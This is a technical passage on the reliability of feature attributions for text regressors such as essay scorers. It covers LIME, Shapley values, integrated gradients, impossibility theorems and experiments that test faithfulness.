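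In the example, fitting a linear model to all four texts with equal weights gives a constant of 3.5, a coefficient of 0 for "good" and one of −1.5 for "not". It predicts 2.0 for "not good", which the model rates 1.5. No coefficients would match all four scores, because a sum of separate word effects can't reproduce an interaction. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating how well the surrogate fits and showing users the result. The library computes R², the share of the variation in scores that the surrogate reproduces (0.69 here), and the surrogate's prediction for the original text. For a regressor, the second figure is especially easy to use, because users can compare it with the model's score and see that the surrogate is off by half a star.

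LIME's default sampling would not produce this fit. It always deletes at least one word, so it can draw only "good", "not" and the empty text. Without the penalty, a linear model fits those three versions exactly, with +1 for "good" and −0.5 for "not", and predicts 3.5 for "not good", which is two stars too high. However, the library also adds the original text to the sample once, and with so few different versions, that one row changes the coefficients a lot. This matters less for an essay, where the sample contains many versions with only a few words missing.

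### Shapley values

The Shapley value, which divided the auction price between two bidders, works for any number of words. Let v(S) be the score when only the words in the set S are present. The attribution of word i in a text of M words is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain word i. The fraction is the share of arrival orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

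Adding "good" first raises the prediction by 1, and adding it after "not" lowers the prediction by 1, so its average contribution is 0. Adding "not" lowers the prediction by 0.5 if it comes first and by 2.5 if it comes second, so its average contribution is −1.5. Each word gets half of the −2 interaction, and the two averages sum to the correct total. Integrated gradients gives the same result if g and n rise together from 0 to 1. Along that path, the slope for "good" is 1 − 2n, which averages 0, and the slope for "not" is −0.5 − 2g, which averages −1.5.

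A word with a Shapley value of 0 can still affect the prediction. Deleting "good" from this review would raise the rating by a full star, but the word's two effects cancel in the average. A reader who sees only the 0 could conclude that the model ignored the word.

The equal-weight fit agrees with the Shapley values here partly because the text is short. If a model adds a bonus only when three words all appear, each word's Shapley value is a third of the bonus, but its coefficient in the equal-weight fit is only a quarter of the bonus. The fit also lowers the constant by a quarter of the bonus, so the surrogate predicts only half the bonus for a text that contains all three words.

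Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. First, the attributions sum to the difference between the score and the output with no words present. Second, absent words get zero. Third, if the model changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before in every context, the word's attribution doesn't fall. LIME with its usual weights can violate the first or third property.

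The difficulty is the number of sets. A 350-word essay has 2^350 of them, or about 2 × 10^105. Lundberg and Lee's approximation, KernelSHAP, fits a linear model to sampled versions of the text, as LIME does, but with the weights

w(S) = (M − 1) / [C(M, |S|) · |S| · (M − |S|)]

where C(M, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. For the empty text and the full text the formula divides by zero, so the weight is infinite, and the fit has to match both scores exactly. With all the sets included, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. KernelSHAP saves time by using only a sample of them, and Lundberg and Lee report that it needs fewer runs than sampling arrival orders for similar accuracy.

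The two surrogates make different errors on the four texts:

| Text | Model | Equal-weight fit | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| "good" | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| "not" | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| "not good" | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The attributions are 0 and −1.5 in both cases. KernelSHAP matches the model exactly on the original text and the fully masked text but is off by a full star on partly masked text, so its agreement with the score of the original text is not evidence that it describes the model well elsewhere.

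Grouping words also reduces the number of model runs. Suppose an essay has five paragraphs of five sentences each. Exact Shapley values for the 25 sentences take 2^25 runs, or about 34 million. Requiring each paragraph's sentences to be added one after another reduces this to about 2,500. Repeatedly halving the essay until only single words remain applies the same restriction at every level, and takes about 90,000 runs for 350 words. Game theorists call the resulting attributions Owen values. This is still a lot of runs for one essay, but sampling can reduce the number further.

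The grouping can change the words' attributions. Suppose a scorer adds 0.6 points when "firstly", "secondly" and "finally" all appear. Without groups, each word gets 0.2. If words are grouped by paragraph and "finally" is in a different paragraph from the other two, it gets 0.3 and they get 0.15 each, although the scorer treats all three alike.

### Deleting, masking and replacing

So far v(S) has meant the score after deleting the other words. Lundberg and Lee instead define it as the expected score given the words in S, averaged over what the missing words might have been. This average is hard to compute, so implementations usually assume that the features are independent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that KernelSHAP makes the same assumption, by default replacing missing features with values from a fixed reference. The assumption is clearly false for text, where a word like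 "not" affects which words can follow it. Most text explainers delete or mask the missing words instead.

Suppose the star-rating model had learned that a mask may hide a negation, and therefore gave 3.4 to a mask followed by "good", compared with 4 for "good" alone. If the other scores stayed the same, the Shapley value of "good" would be −0.3 and that of "not" would be −1.2. The rating of "not good" would still be 1.5 and the two values would still sum to −1.5, so a completeness check would not detect the difference.

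By default, the LIME library deletes words and treats every occurrence of a word as one feature. The documentation recommends switching this off for models that use word order, including all transformers. LIME then treats each position separately and replaces hidden words with the string "UNKWORDZ". An essay can end up with 170 copies of this string, and a scorer that penalises misspellings may count each one as an error, so for BERT it makes more sense to supply the model's own mask token. ferret, a library of explanation methods for language models, runs LIME with masking by default.

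Either way, the scorer has to rate texts unlike any it saw in training, and its scores for them may be unreliable.

### Seeds, samples and neighbourhoods

LIME and KernelSHAP sample random versions of the text, so two runs on the same essay give different attributions. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty in LIME's explanations. Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025), in *Green LIME*, note that a variable can appear to raise the prediction in one run and lower it in the next. They studied regression on tabular data, but there is reason to expect more instability with essays, which have many more features.

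A rough calculation for the essay that scored 4.2 shows how large the sampling noise can be. The essay scored 3.2 points above an empty page, so if it has 350 words, the average word contributes about 0.009 points. Suppose each version hides every word with probability one half, and the surrogate's predictions typically differ from the scorer's output by 0.3 points. With 5,000 equally weighted versions, the standard error of a coefficient is about 2 × 0.3 / √5000, or 0.008 points, which is about as large as the average word's effect. The few words with large effects will stand out, but the order of the rest is mostly chance. Halving the noise takes four times as many runs. Fixing the random seed makes the explanation repeatable but no more accurate.

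The default sample size depends on the software. ELI5, another explanation library, also uses 5,000 versions. Ferret uses the square of the token count, up to 5,000. Interpreto defaults to only 100 and makes each change with probability 0.5. For a 350-word essay, 100 versions are too few to determine 350 separate coefficients. Nearly every version would also be missing between 147 and 203 words, so none would be close to the original.

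Running the model on more altered versions of a text costs more money. Stadler and colleagues note that explaining each prediction as soon as the model makes it could multiply the number of model runs by 5,000. If estimating a language-model judge's expected score takes 20 sampled grades, one explanation would take 100,000 calls. Stadler and colleagues use the statistical theory of experimental design to choose versions that are each as informative as possible, but they developed this method for tables of numbers.

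LIME also requires choosing a bandwidth, and a larger sample doesn't help with that choice. In an example from Mardaoui and Garreau, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth and consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects.

### Words or phrases

Much of the disagreement over "not good" comes from treating the words as separate units. If the phrase is a single unit, occlusion and the Shapley value both give it −1.5, and that score doesn't have to be divided between the words.

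Another option is to keep the words and add the phrase as a further feature. ELI5 does this by default, fitting its surrogate to pairs of adjacent words as well as single ones. In the example, such a surrogate could give "good" +1, "not" −0.5 and "not good" −2, which reproduces all four scores. A reader could then see that "good" raises a review's score except after "not", which a single value of 0 or −1 for "good" doesn't show. But a long text has many more pairs to estimate. ELI5 can also give a word a separate coefficient for each position, though according to its documentation this may be noisier and need a larger sample.

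Interactions like this also occur in real documents. Wu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction*, applied LIME to models that predict loan defaults from loan officers' written assessments, using 2,460 small-business loans from a Chinese bank. They found that the effect of important words depended on context. Those models were classifiers, but a regression model applied to the same assessments would process the same language.

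Sentences are often a better unit than words for essays. A student can revise a sentence but can't act on an attribution of 0.009 points for the word "the". Sentences also have larger effects, and there are fewer of them, so the same number of model runs gives steadier estimates.

### When the scorer rewards length

Deleting a word also shortens the text. Suppose an essay scorer adds 0.004 points for every word, so that length contributes 1.4 of a 350-word essay's 3.2 points. Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values based on deletion all include this 0.004 in every word's attribution. A word whose meaning lowers the score by 0.003 then gets an attribution of +0.001, as if its meaning had raised the score.

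The +0.001 attribution is faithful because deleting the word would lower the score by that amount. But a student who sees the word highlighted in green will probably conclude that she chose it well.

The methods can also give length different amounts of credit. If the length bonus stops growing at 300 words, deleting one word from a 350-word essay doesn't change the bonus, so occlusion gives length no credit. LIME gives it some, because most of the shortened versions it samples are well under 300 words. Shapley values distribute the entire bonus among the words. KernelSHAP puts half of its weight on versions with fewer than half the words, compared with about 18 percent for LIME, so its results depend more on how the model scores very short texts.

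Shortening a text can also affect the words that remain. Mardaoui and Garreau analysed LIME for models that represent a text by TF-IDF, a list of word frequencies in which rare words count for more, and scale the list to a fixed Euclidean length. When LIME deletes many words, this scaling increases the values of the rest. For example, if a text has 100 equally weighted words, each has a value of 0.1, and after 75 deletions each remaining word has a value of 0.2. BERT scorers don't use TF-IDF, but those that average their token vectors behave similarly, because each remaining token makes up a larger share of the average.

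Masking keeps the number of words constant, which removes the direct effect of length from the attributions. That effect becomes part of the baseline score, since a page of 350 masks may score higher than an empty page. Masking suits a student who wants to know which of her words raised the score, while deletion is more informative for a teacher who suspects that the scorer rewards padding. The teacher could also replace a paragraph with irrelevant text of the same length. If the score hardly changes, the paragraph's contribution came mostly from its length.

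### Intervals on attributions

The simplest way to show sampling noise is to run LIME or KernelSHAP, say, 20 times with different seeds and report the range of each word's scores. If a word's range includes zero, the explanation shouldn't colour it as a strength or a weakness. The ranges shrink as each run samples more perturbed texts. They don't show how the scores depend on the bandwidth or on whether words are deleted or masked, because every run uses the same settings.

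The scorer's own error is a separate source of uncertainty. If a scorer's grades are often half a point away from a teacher's, an attribution of 0.1 may describe the model exactly and still be a poor guide to the essay's quality. *Calibrated Explanations for Regression* (Löfström, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) extends an earlier method for classifiers to regression. The method calibrates the model's prediction, gives it a confidence interval and attaches a measure of uncertainty to each feature's importance. The extended method can also explain the probability that the true value lies below a threshold the user chooses. For an essay, that could be the probability that a teacher would give less than 3.5, which is close to what a student near the class mean wants to know.

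The method's explanations are conditional rules, which suit tabular data better than essays. A rule can cover flats larger than 80 square metres, for example, but a word has no such value to compare with a threshold. Anyone applying these intervals to individual words would first have to decide what an absent word means, then check on essays with known grades that the intervals are as reliable as claimed.

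## What mathematics proves about the reliability of attributions

Running LIME twenty times shows how much its attributions vary, but not whether the value they vary around is good. Mathematicians can calculate that value for simple models. They have also proved limits that apply to whole families of methods, however many times a user runs the model.

### What LIME converges to

Mardaoui and Garreau prove that LIME's coefficients settle on fixed values as the number of altered texts grows. They assume only that the model's output stays within some bound. Since LIME always fits a real-valued output, the result covers text regressors. If the bandwidth is very large and the text is long, the value for word j is roughly

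β_j ≈ 3 · (average score of versions that keep word j − the same average for a typical word)

The factor of 3 gives a word a coefficient of 1 if the model simply adds 1 whenever the word is present.

Their main example is a linear model on TF-IDF values, f = Σ λ_j φ_j, where φ_j is the scaled frequency of word j in the text and λ_j is its weight. If no single word dominates the text, the coefficients approach

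β_j ≈ 1.36 · λ_j · φ_j

The attributions have the correct signs and ranking, but they are about a third too large. A word that contributes 0.10 stars gets an attribution of 0.136. The excess comes from rescaling the TF-IDF list after each deletion, and it matters when attributions are meant to be read in stars or grade points.

Mardaoui and Garreau also analyse small decision trees. One tree returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". For a long review with all three words, their formulas give "food" about 0.7 and the other two about 0.2 each, close to the Shapley values of 0.67 and 0.17. Occlusion gives all three words zero, because removing any one of them leaves the output at 1.

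LIME's explanations are also linear in the model. If a school averages the outputs of two scoring models, LIME's explanation of the average is the average of the two explanations, apart from sampling noise. Mardaoui and Garreau confirmed this on two random-forest regressors.

These results justify trusting LIME's ranking on a linear TF-IDF scorer, but LIME is unnecessary there because the weights can be read directly. They provide little information about LIME's reliability on a BERT scorer. The guarantee also requires more than 10^83 versions of a review with 35 different words at the default bandwidth, ignoring constants. In practice, the results of 100 runs with the default 5,000 versions clustered around the predicted values, so the bound is far too pessimistic for short reviews. It is unclear how pessimistic it is for a 350-word essay.

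### Attention, gradients and LIME on one small model

Transformers such as BERT mix information between tokens using attention weights. These weights are never negative and add up to 1, so they look like a ready-made attribution. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) compares them with gradients and LIME on a model small enough to analyse by hand, with one attention layer followed by a linear layer. The model classifies reviews as positive when its output is above zero, but the paper's formulas explain the output itself, so they also hold for a regressor of the same design.

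In the simplest version the score is

f = Σ α_t · c_t

where α_t is the attention on token t and c_t is what the token's content adds to the score per unit of attention. Attention as an explanation reports α_t and ignores c_t. A word can therefore get the most attention and add nothing to the score. LIME's coefficient is approximately proportional to α_t c_t − α_m c_m, where m is the token that replaces the word, so it does take the content into account. It also depends on the replacement, and a word that happens to act like the replacement token gets about zero.

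Their formula for the gradient, multiplied by the token's embedding, simplifies to

α_t · [c_t + s_t · (c_t − f)]

where s_t is the raw attention score, before the model converts it into a weight. Suppose the text scores 2 and the word "lucid" has α = 0.05, c = 4 and s = −3. Gradient times input gives 0.05 · (4 − 3 · 2) = −0.10. LIME gives "lucid" a positive coefficient if the replacement token is neutral. The signs differ because stretching the word's embedding makes its raw attention score more negative, and the text loses more from the reduced attention than it gains from the stronger content.

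Real scorers have many layers, and the LIME formula assumes a long text without repeated words. But the example shows that two methods can disagree about the sign of a word's attribution even without sampling noise or programming errors.

### Guessing what the model would do

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much broader theorem, which covers every method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. Shapley values and integrated gradients both meet these conditions.

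The theorem concerns whether a user can tell from the attributions alone which of two ways a model behaves near a given input. Each behaviour is a way the output might vary as one feature moves slightly around its present value. For instance, the output might rise or fall as the feature increases. The user already knows that the model behaves in one of these two ways.

There are two assumptions:

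- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline puts some weight outside that neighbourhood.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition and linear models don't.

Let sensitivity be the probability that she correctly reports the second behaviour, and specificity the probability that she correctly reports the first, each for the least favourable model. Then for any rule she might use,

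specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves equality, so she can't be sure of doing better than a coin.

The reason is easiest to see with one feature. Suppose a scorer uses only the share of an essay that is quotation. It gives 2 to an essay with none and 3 to this essay, which is 30 percent quotation. Completeness requires an attribution of +1. But the score may have risen steadily from 2 to 3, or it may have peaked at 20 percent and then fallen to 3. More quotation would raise the score in the first case and lower it in the second, yet the attribution is the same. In general, Bilodeau and colleagues show that any attribution can occur together with any local behaviour of the model.

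The theorem doesn't directly cover a word that is either present or absent. Bilodeau and colleagues say that their proof would extend to discrete features with more than a few values, but presence has only two. The "not good" review shows that the same problem arises anyway. Model A below is the star-rating model from before, and B and C are two alternatives:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
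| Empty text | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| "good" | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| "not" | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| "not good" | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Shapley value of "good" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value of "not" | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Effect of deleting "good" from "not good" | +1 | 0 | −1 |

All three models give "not good" the same rating and the same attributions. Deleting "good" raises the rating by one star in A, leaves it unchanged in B and lowers it by one star in C. A reader who sees an attribution of 0 for "good" can't tell which of these would happen.

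Longer texts make this worse. In a 350-word essay, the effect of deleting a word from the full essay gets only 1/350 of the weight in that word's Shapley value. *Null importance* (2026) draws the same distinction, noting that a feature can have zero effect in the full model but a nonzero average contribution to smaller sets.

The theorem applies to integrated gradients because the features are embedding coordinates, which vary continuously. However, it then concerns how the model responds to a small shift in one coordinate, and no edit to an essay produces exactly that shift.

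"No better than guessing" describes the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that attributions are more reliable on trained models. First, they proved that for models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random, and suitable baselines, the attribution at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the slope in more than a quarter of cases. Second, they trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, and Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images. One of the tabular datasets was a regression problem (predicting the age of abalone, a shellfish), and none of the data was text.

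Their alternative is to run the model on the changes of interest. For continuous features, this can take many runs. In one of their examples, checking whether a model responds to any of ten features takes about 20,000 runs. Finding out what happens when a student deletes a given word takes only one extra run.

### Results that depend on classes

The results so far hold for models that output a real number, but some others apply only to classifiers. *Bilodeau and colleagues* describe one by Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, who proved that attributions can lead to wrong advice near a decision boundary if they change smoothly with the input. A regressor has no such boundary unless someone adds one, such as a pass mark.

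*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that, for classifiers with yes-or-no features, Shapley-based scores can give credit to irrelevant features. It treats a feature as irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of features that is enough to fix the predicted class. This definition is hard to apply to an essay scorer, whose output shifts slightly with nearly every word, unless the user specifies how large a shift counts. But regression models can have the same underlying problem. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs a counterexample from a two-feature regression model and reports similar failures for smooth models.

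*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a limit that applies to any kind of model. When features are strongly correlated, equally accurate versions of a model can rely on them differently, and then no ranking of those features can be faithful to each version, stable across retraining, and complete. Suppose a school trains an essay scorer twice, and one version relies more on essay length while the other relies more on the number of different words. A faithful ranking has to change between versions, so a ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of them. Leaving the two features unranked avoids the conflict but makes the ranking incomplete. The paper is a preprint, but the proof is only a few lines long and a computer has checked it, so the main question is how often retraining changes which correlated features real scorers rely on most.

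### Do the axioms single out one method?

Sundararajan and colleagues tried to identify the correct attribution mathematically, using axioms that any good method should satisfy. Besides completeness and linearity, they required that a feature with no influence get an attribution of zero, and that two models with identical outputs get identical attributions. They claimed that only path methods satisfy all four axioms. A path method adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, and integrated gradients uses a straight line.

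They cited as proof a theorem by Friedman about sharing the cost of a project. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that the theorem assumes that costs never fall when someone demands more, and that nobody pays a negative share. Neither assumption holds for neural networks, because their output can fall as an input rises and attributions can be negative. The claim is false when read as Friedman's theorem requires.

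Routes that double back cause the trouble. Suppose a grade equals content times language, and both rise from 0 to 1. Let the route raise content, raise language, lower content, lower language, and then raise content and language again, in that order. Content gets −1 and language gets +2. These attributions add up to the grade of 1 and satisfy the other axioms, but content's is negative even though better content never lowers the grade in this model.

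Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim by adding an axiom: if moving any feature from its baseline value toward its input value never lowers the output, no attribution may be negative. The methods that satisfy all the axioms are those that average attributions over paths from the baseline to the input on which no feature reverses direction. They include integrated gradients and the Shapley value.

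*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) adds other axioms that do leave integrated gradients as the only candidate. One of these is that changing a feature's units must not change its attribution. Even if the proofs are sound, they don't settle which method to use, because Lundberg and Lee's three properties single out the Shapley value in the same way, and the two methods divide some grades differently. Choosing between the methods therefore means choosing between sets of axioms, and it is hard to see what would decide that choice.

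Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) show in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that if a model is nearly linear, any reasonably stable method that satisfies the shared axioms must give nearly the same result as the gradient times the distance from the baseline. The possible difference grows with the model's curvature, so methods that satisfy the axioms can still disagree about interactions such as "not good". Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider completeness and the zero rule too restrictive and keep only linearity.

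None of these axioms specifies which baseline to use. Integrated gradients multiplies each feature's average gradient by the difference between its input and baseline values. With a black image as the baseline, every black pixel therefore gets zero attribution, even if it is part of a blackbird the model is identifying. Likewise, if the baseline for a student's essay is a classmate's essay and both open with "However", that word gets zero attribution, regardless of how it affects the predicted score.

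### The narrower question

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn interpret an attribution as the amount a feature contributed to the change in output between the baseline and the input. On this reading, defenders of these methods can reply that the 0 for "good" is correct, because an attribution isn't meant to predict the effect of an edit, such as deleting the word.

This defence of the mathematics is fair, but it rules out most of the uses people have for attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials by Ruishan Liu and colleagues, who interpreted Shapley values close to zero as meaning that certain eligibility rules had no effect on a trial's survival result. The narrower reading doesn't support that conclusion. A student who leaves a sentence unchanged because its attribution is zero makes the same mistake.

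The narrower question also has no single answer until someone defines what it means for a word to be absent. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) acknowledges that this choice may depend on the user, but says users must understand the assumptions behind it. A display for an essay would at least have to state whether the software deleted or masked the missing words.

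## Experiments that test whether attributions are faithful to the model

The proofs show what can go wrong with attributions, but not how often it goes wrong on a trained scorer. Experiments can measure that, although nobody knows which words a neural network relied on, so researchers have no correct answer to compare the attributions against. Some use a substitute, such as the change in the output when they delete the top-ranked words. Others plant an answer in the training data and check whether the attributions match it. Nearly all of these researchers have worked with classifiers. Many developers don't test their explanations at all. Islam, Weber and colleagues, in *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models*, cite a review in which 81 percent of works that called a machine-learning application explainable did not measure the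 quality of the explanations.

### Deleting the top-ranked words

If an attribution correctly identifies the words that matter, deleting them should change the output a lot. DeYoung and colleagues built two measures on this idea in 2020, and both became standard. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, write them as averages over every possible number of deletions. For a text x of L words,

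comprehensiveness = 1/(L + 1) · Σ [f(x) − f(x without its top l words)]

sufficiency = 1/(L + 1) · Σ [f(x) − f(only the top l words of x)]

where l runs from 0 to L. For a classifier, f is the probability of the predicted class. Comprehensiveness is high if the probability collapses as soon as the top words go. Sufficiency is low, which is good, if a few top words are enough to restore the probability.

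Removing a word can raise or lower a regressor's score. *BEExAI*, which covers regressors as well as classifiers but only on tabular data, therefore ranks features by the absolute value of their attributions and averages the absolute change in the prediction. Ranking by signed attributions instead made the sufficiency curve hard to read, because removing the most positive features changed the result noticeably, removing the middle ones hardly changed it, and removing the most negative ones changed it again.

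Absolute values cause a different problem. Suppose a scorer gives an empty text 3.0, adds 0.6 for "insightful" and 0.1 for "also", and subtracts 0.5 for "vague", so a text with all three words scores 3.2. The table compares the correct ranking by size with one that puts "also" ahead of "vague".

| Words deleted | Correct: insightful, vague, also | Wrong: insightful, also, vague |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 (change 0) | 3.2 (change 0) |
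| 1 | 2.6 (change 0.6) | 2.6 (change 0.6) |
| 2 | 3.1 (change 0.1) | 2.5 (change 0.7) |
| 3 | 3.0 (change 0.2) | 3.0 (change 0.2) |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.225 | 0.375 |

The wrong ranking gets the better result because deleting "vague" cancels most of the effect of deleting "insightful". A fairer test for a regressor would keep the signs of the attributions and use two runs. The first run deletes words from the most positive attribution to the most negative and measures how far the score falls. The second deletes them in the opposite order and measures how far the score rises. For an additive scorer like this one, the correct attributions get the best possible result in both runs. Aghababaei and colleagues used absolute values when they compared gradient methods on the agency regressor, so cancellation may have affected their ranking of the methods too.

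An average change of 0.4 is large on a scale from 1 to 5 but trivial on one from 0 to 100, so results also depend on the scale. *BEExAI* rescales the target values to run from 0 to 1. For a neural network trained on data about diamonds, comprehensiveness was then 0.110 for Shapley values, 0.105 for integrated gradients, 0.101 for LIME and 0.077 for saliency. The standard deviation across random seeds was about 0.005, so the first three are hard to tell apart. Reward scores have no fixed range, so a tester would have to divide the change in score by something like the standard deviation of the scores over many answers.

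### Text with words missing

When deleting a word changes a model's prediction, the cause may be the loss of an important word or the broken text left behind. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024) explains why masking words instead doesn't solve this problem. Pretraining for models like BERT usually masks only 12 or 15 percent of tokens, while a deletion test masks up to 100 percent, and fine-tuning can make a model lose its ability to handle masks. When Madsen and colleagues masked every token, classifiers with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than always guessing the most common class.

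An earlier remedy was to delete the top-ranked words throughout the training data, train a new model on the remainder and measure how much accuracy it lost. This takes a lot of computation, and it tests the new model instead of the one people use. Madsen and colleagues instead change the original model's training once, leaving half of each batch of texts intact. For each text in the other half, they draw a masking rate between 0 and 100 percent and mask that share of its tokens at random. Accuracy on intact text did not fall. A statistical test of the model's internal activations also stopped flagging masked text as unusual, except on a few datasets when every token was masked.

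With models trained this way, researchers masked the tenth of the tokens with the highest attributions, recomputed the attributions, masked the next tenth, and so on. They then compared the accuracy curve with the curve for random masking. A larger area between the two means a more faithful method. On short film reviews, the area was 51.6 percent for occlusion, 31.8 percent for integrated gradients and 12.2 percent for the gradient norm. Signed gradient times input did worse than random masking, at −3.7 percent. Signs help a lot in this test, because masking only the words that support a class can push the model to the opposite one. Without signs, integrated gradients scored only 13.7 percent. The test also favors occlusion, because both work by masking.

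All 16 datasets were classification tasks. To apply the method to an essay scorer, one would replace accuracy with squared error and train the scorer on masked essays with their original grades. When every token is masked, the scorer should then predict the average grade for essays of that length, because the average minimises squared error. A fully masked essay would therefore be a meaningful baseline, and complete attributions computed from it would explain why an essay scored above or below the average for its length. But a school that already has a scorer would have to retrain it, so the explanation would no longer be purely post-hoc. Most reward models also lack a mask token, and Madsen and colleagues leave such models to future work.

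Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, tested a gentler kind of deletion that needs no retraining. For comprehensiveness, they set randomly chosen numbers in each word's embedding to zero, removing a larger share for words with higher attributions. To judge the measures, they paired each real attribution with a random one and counted how often the real one got the better result. The gentler version raised this share from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. These figures are low, since chance would give 0.5, although ties may account for some of the failures. The inputs are still unnatural, because real words don't have partly zeroed embeddings.

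Zhao and Aletras tested only classifiers, and their formulas count any rise in the predicted probability as no change. Using the formulas on a regressor would require dropping that rule, because a rise in the score is as informative as a fall. It would also require rescaling the attributions to lie between 0 and 1, which removes their signs.

### A search that optimises the test

Zhou and Shah noticed that an explanation method can optimise these measures directly. Each measure is a sum, and each term depends only on the words ranked so far, so a step-by-step search can find a ranking that scores very well. The search tries every word in first place, keeps the 100 best partial rankings, tries every remaining word in second place, and continues until it has ranked every word.

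This search reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740 on a sentiment classifier, compared with 0.682 for LIME, the best of the established methods. Even a search that kept only one partial ranking beat LIME, and it took 0.38 seconds per text compared with LIME's 4.75. Zhou and Shah conclude that anyone who accepts comprehensiveness and sufficiency as measures of quality has little reason to use LIME.

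Zhou and Shah checked whether the search exploits quirks of the measure and found little sign that it does. When words were removed in the order the search ranked them, the predicted class changed after 25.2 percent were gone, compared with 28.1 percent for LIME. The search's rankings were also about as robust as the others to noise that shuffled the order. Their results cast doubt on some other measures. Occlusion gets a perfect 1.0 on one that correlates attributions with the effects of single deletions, because its attributions are those effects, and random rankings came first on another.

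The search was run only on classifiers, but it works for any model that returns a number. It would choose the wrong ranking in the three-word example if it used the absolute-value version of comprehensiveness, because that version gives the wrong ranking the higher value. It also only ranks the words and doesn't estimate how many grade points each one contributes.

### Planted words

A researcher who controls the training data can make a model depend on particular words. In 2022, Bastings and colleagues planted artificial clues in real datasets and checked whether attributions pointed to them. According to Madsen and colleagues, Bastings and colleagues concluded that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task.

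Zhou and Shah ran a version of this test on film reviews. They replaced each review's label with a random one, so the original text no longer predicted the label. They added a word to each review to match its new label, such as "excellent" or "awful". In a second version, they added a sentence, such as "A total waste of time." A model can do well on this data only by using the added text. If n words were added, precision is the share of them that appear among the n top-ranked words.

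| Method | Comprehensiveness (ordinary reviews) | Precision, planted word | Precision, planted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.740 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Gradient norm | 0.327 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.06 | 0.25 |

The gradient norm is the worst real method in the deletion test but close to the best at finding planted sentences. All the methods have trouble with these sentences, and the test itself may be partly the reason. A model can recognise "A total waste of time." from "waste" alone, and an attribution that correctly ignores "of" then loses precision.

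These models were all classifiers, but planting a word would work even better for a regressor. Researchers could insert a rare word into some training essays and raise those essays' grades by 0.5, then insert it into new essays, confirm that the scorer adds 0.5, and check whether the word's attribution is also 0.5. Unlike the classifier version, this would test the attribution's size as well as its rank, so it would catch errors such as LIME's overestimate by a third on TF-IDF models. Success would still be only weak evidence that the method is faithful for features spread over a whole essay, such as the quality of its argument.

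Islam and colleagues built reference attributions for a regression model, but one that uses tabular data rather than text. They generated synthetic records that imitate flight-delay data, trained a model on them, and compared SHAP and LIME with attributions computed from the model's parameters. They checked these reference attributions by deleting features, so the reference also depends on a deletion test.

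### Text mosaics

*TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues, 2024) tests faithfulness without deleting text or retraining the model. It joins sentences from different classes into one text, called a mosaic. In a mosaic of two negative and two positive review sentences, the evidence for "negative" should lie in the negative sentences and the evidence against it in the positive ones. The TextFocus score is the share of the total attribution that falls where expected, adjusted for sentence length. Random attributions score about 0.5.

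Integrated gradients averaged 0.918 on short film reviews, 0.830 on long ones and 0.943 on tweets labelled by emotion. LIME averaged 0.902, 0.852 and 0.845. The gradient, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP all averaged about 0.5.

The test is coarse because an attribution that spreads its credit evenly over the right sentences gets a perfect score. A class label also doesn't guarantee where the evidence is, since a positive review can contain a complaint. Mariotti and colleagues list this among the test's limitations. They used only sentences that the model classified correctly, which makes the expected answer more reliable but leaves out the model's errors, the predictions that most need explaining.

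For a regressor, one could build a mosaic by joining a high-scoring passage to a low-scoring one. The expected signs of the attributions then depend on the baseline, since even a weak paragraph raises the score relative to an empty text. The test also requires the scorer to respond to each passage in the mosaic much as it does to the passage alone. This is plausible for BERTAgent on short texts, but less so for an essay scorer, which may lower the score of the whole text because the two passages don't fit together.

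### Random weights and small changes

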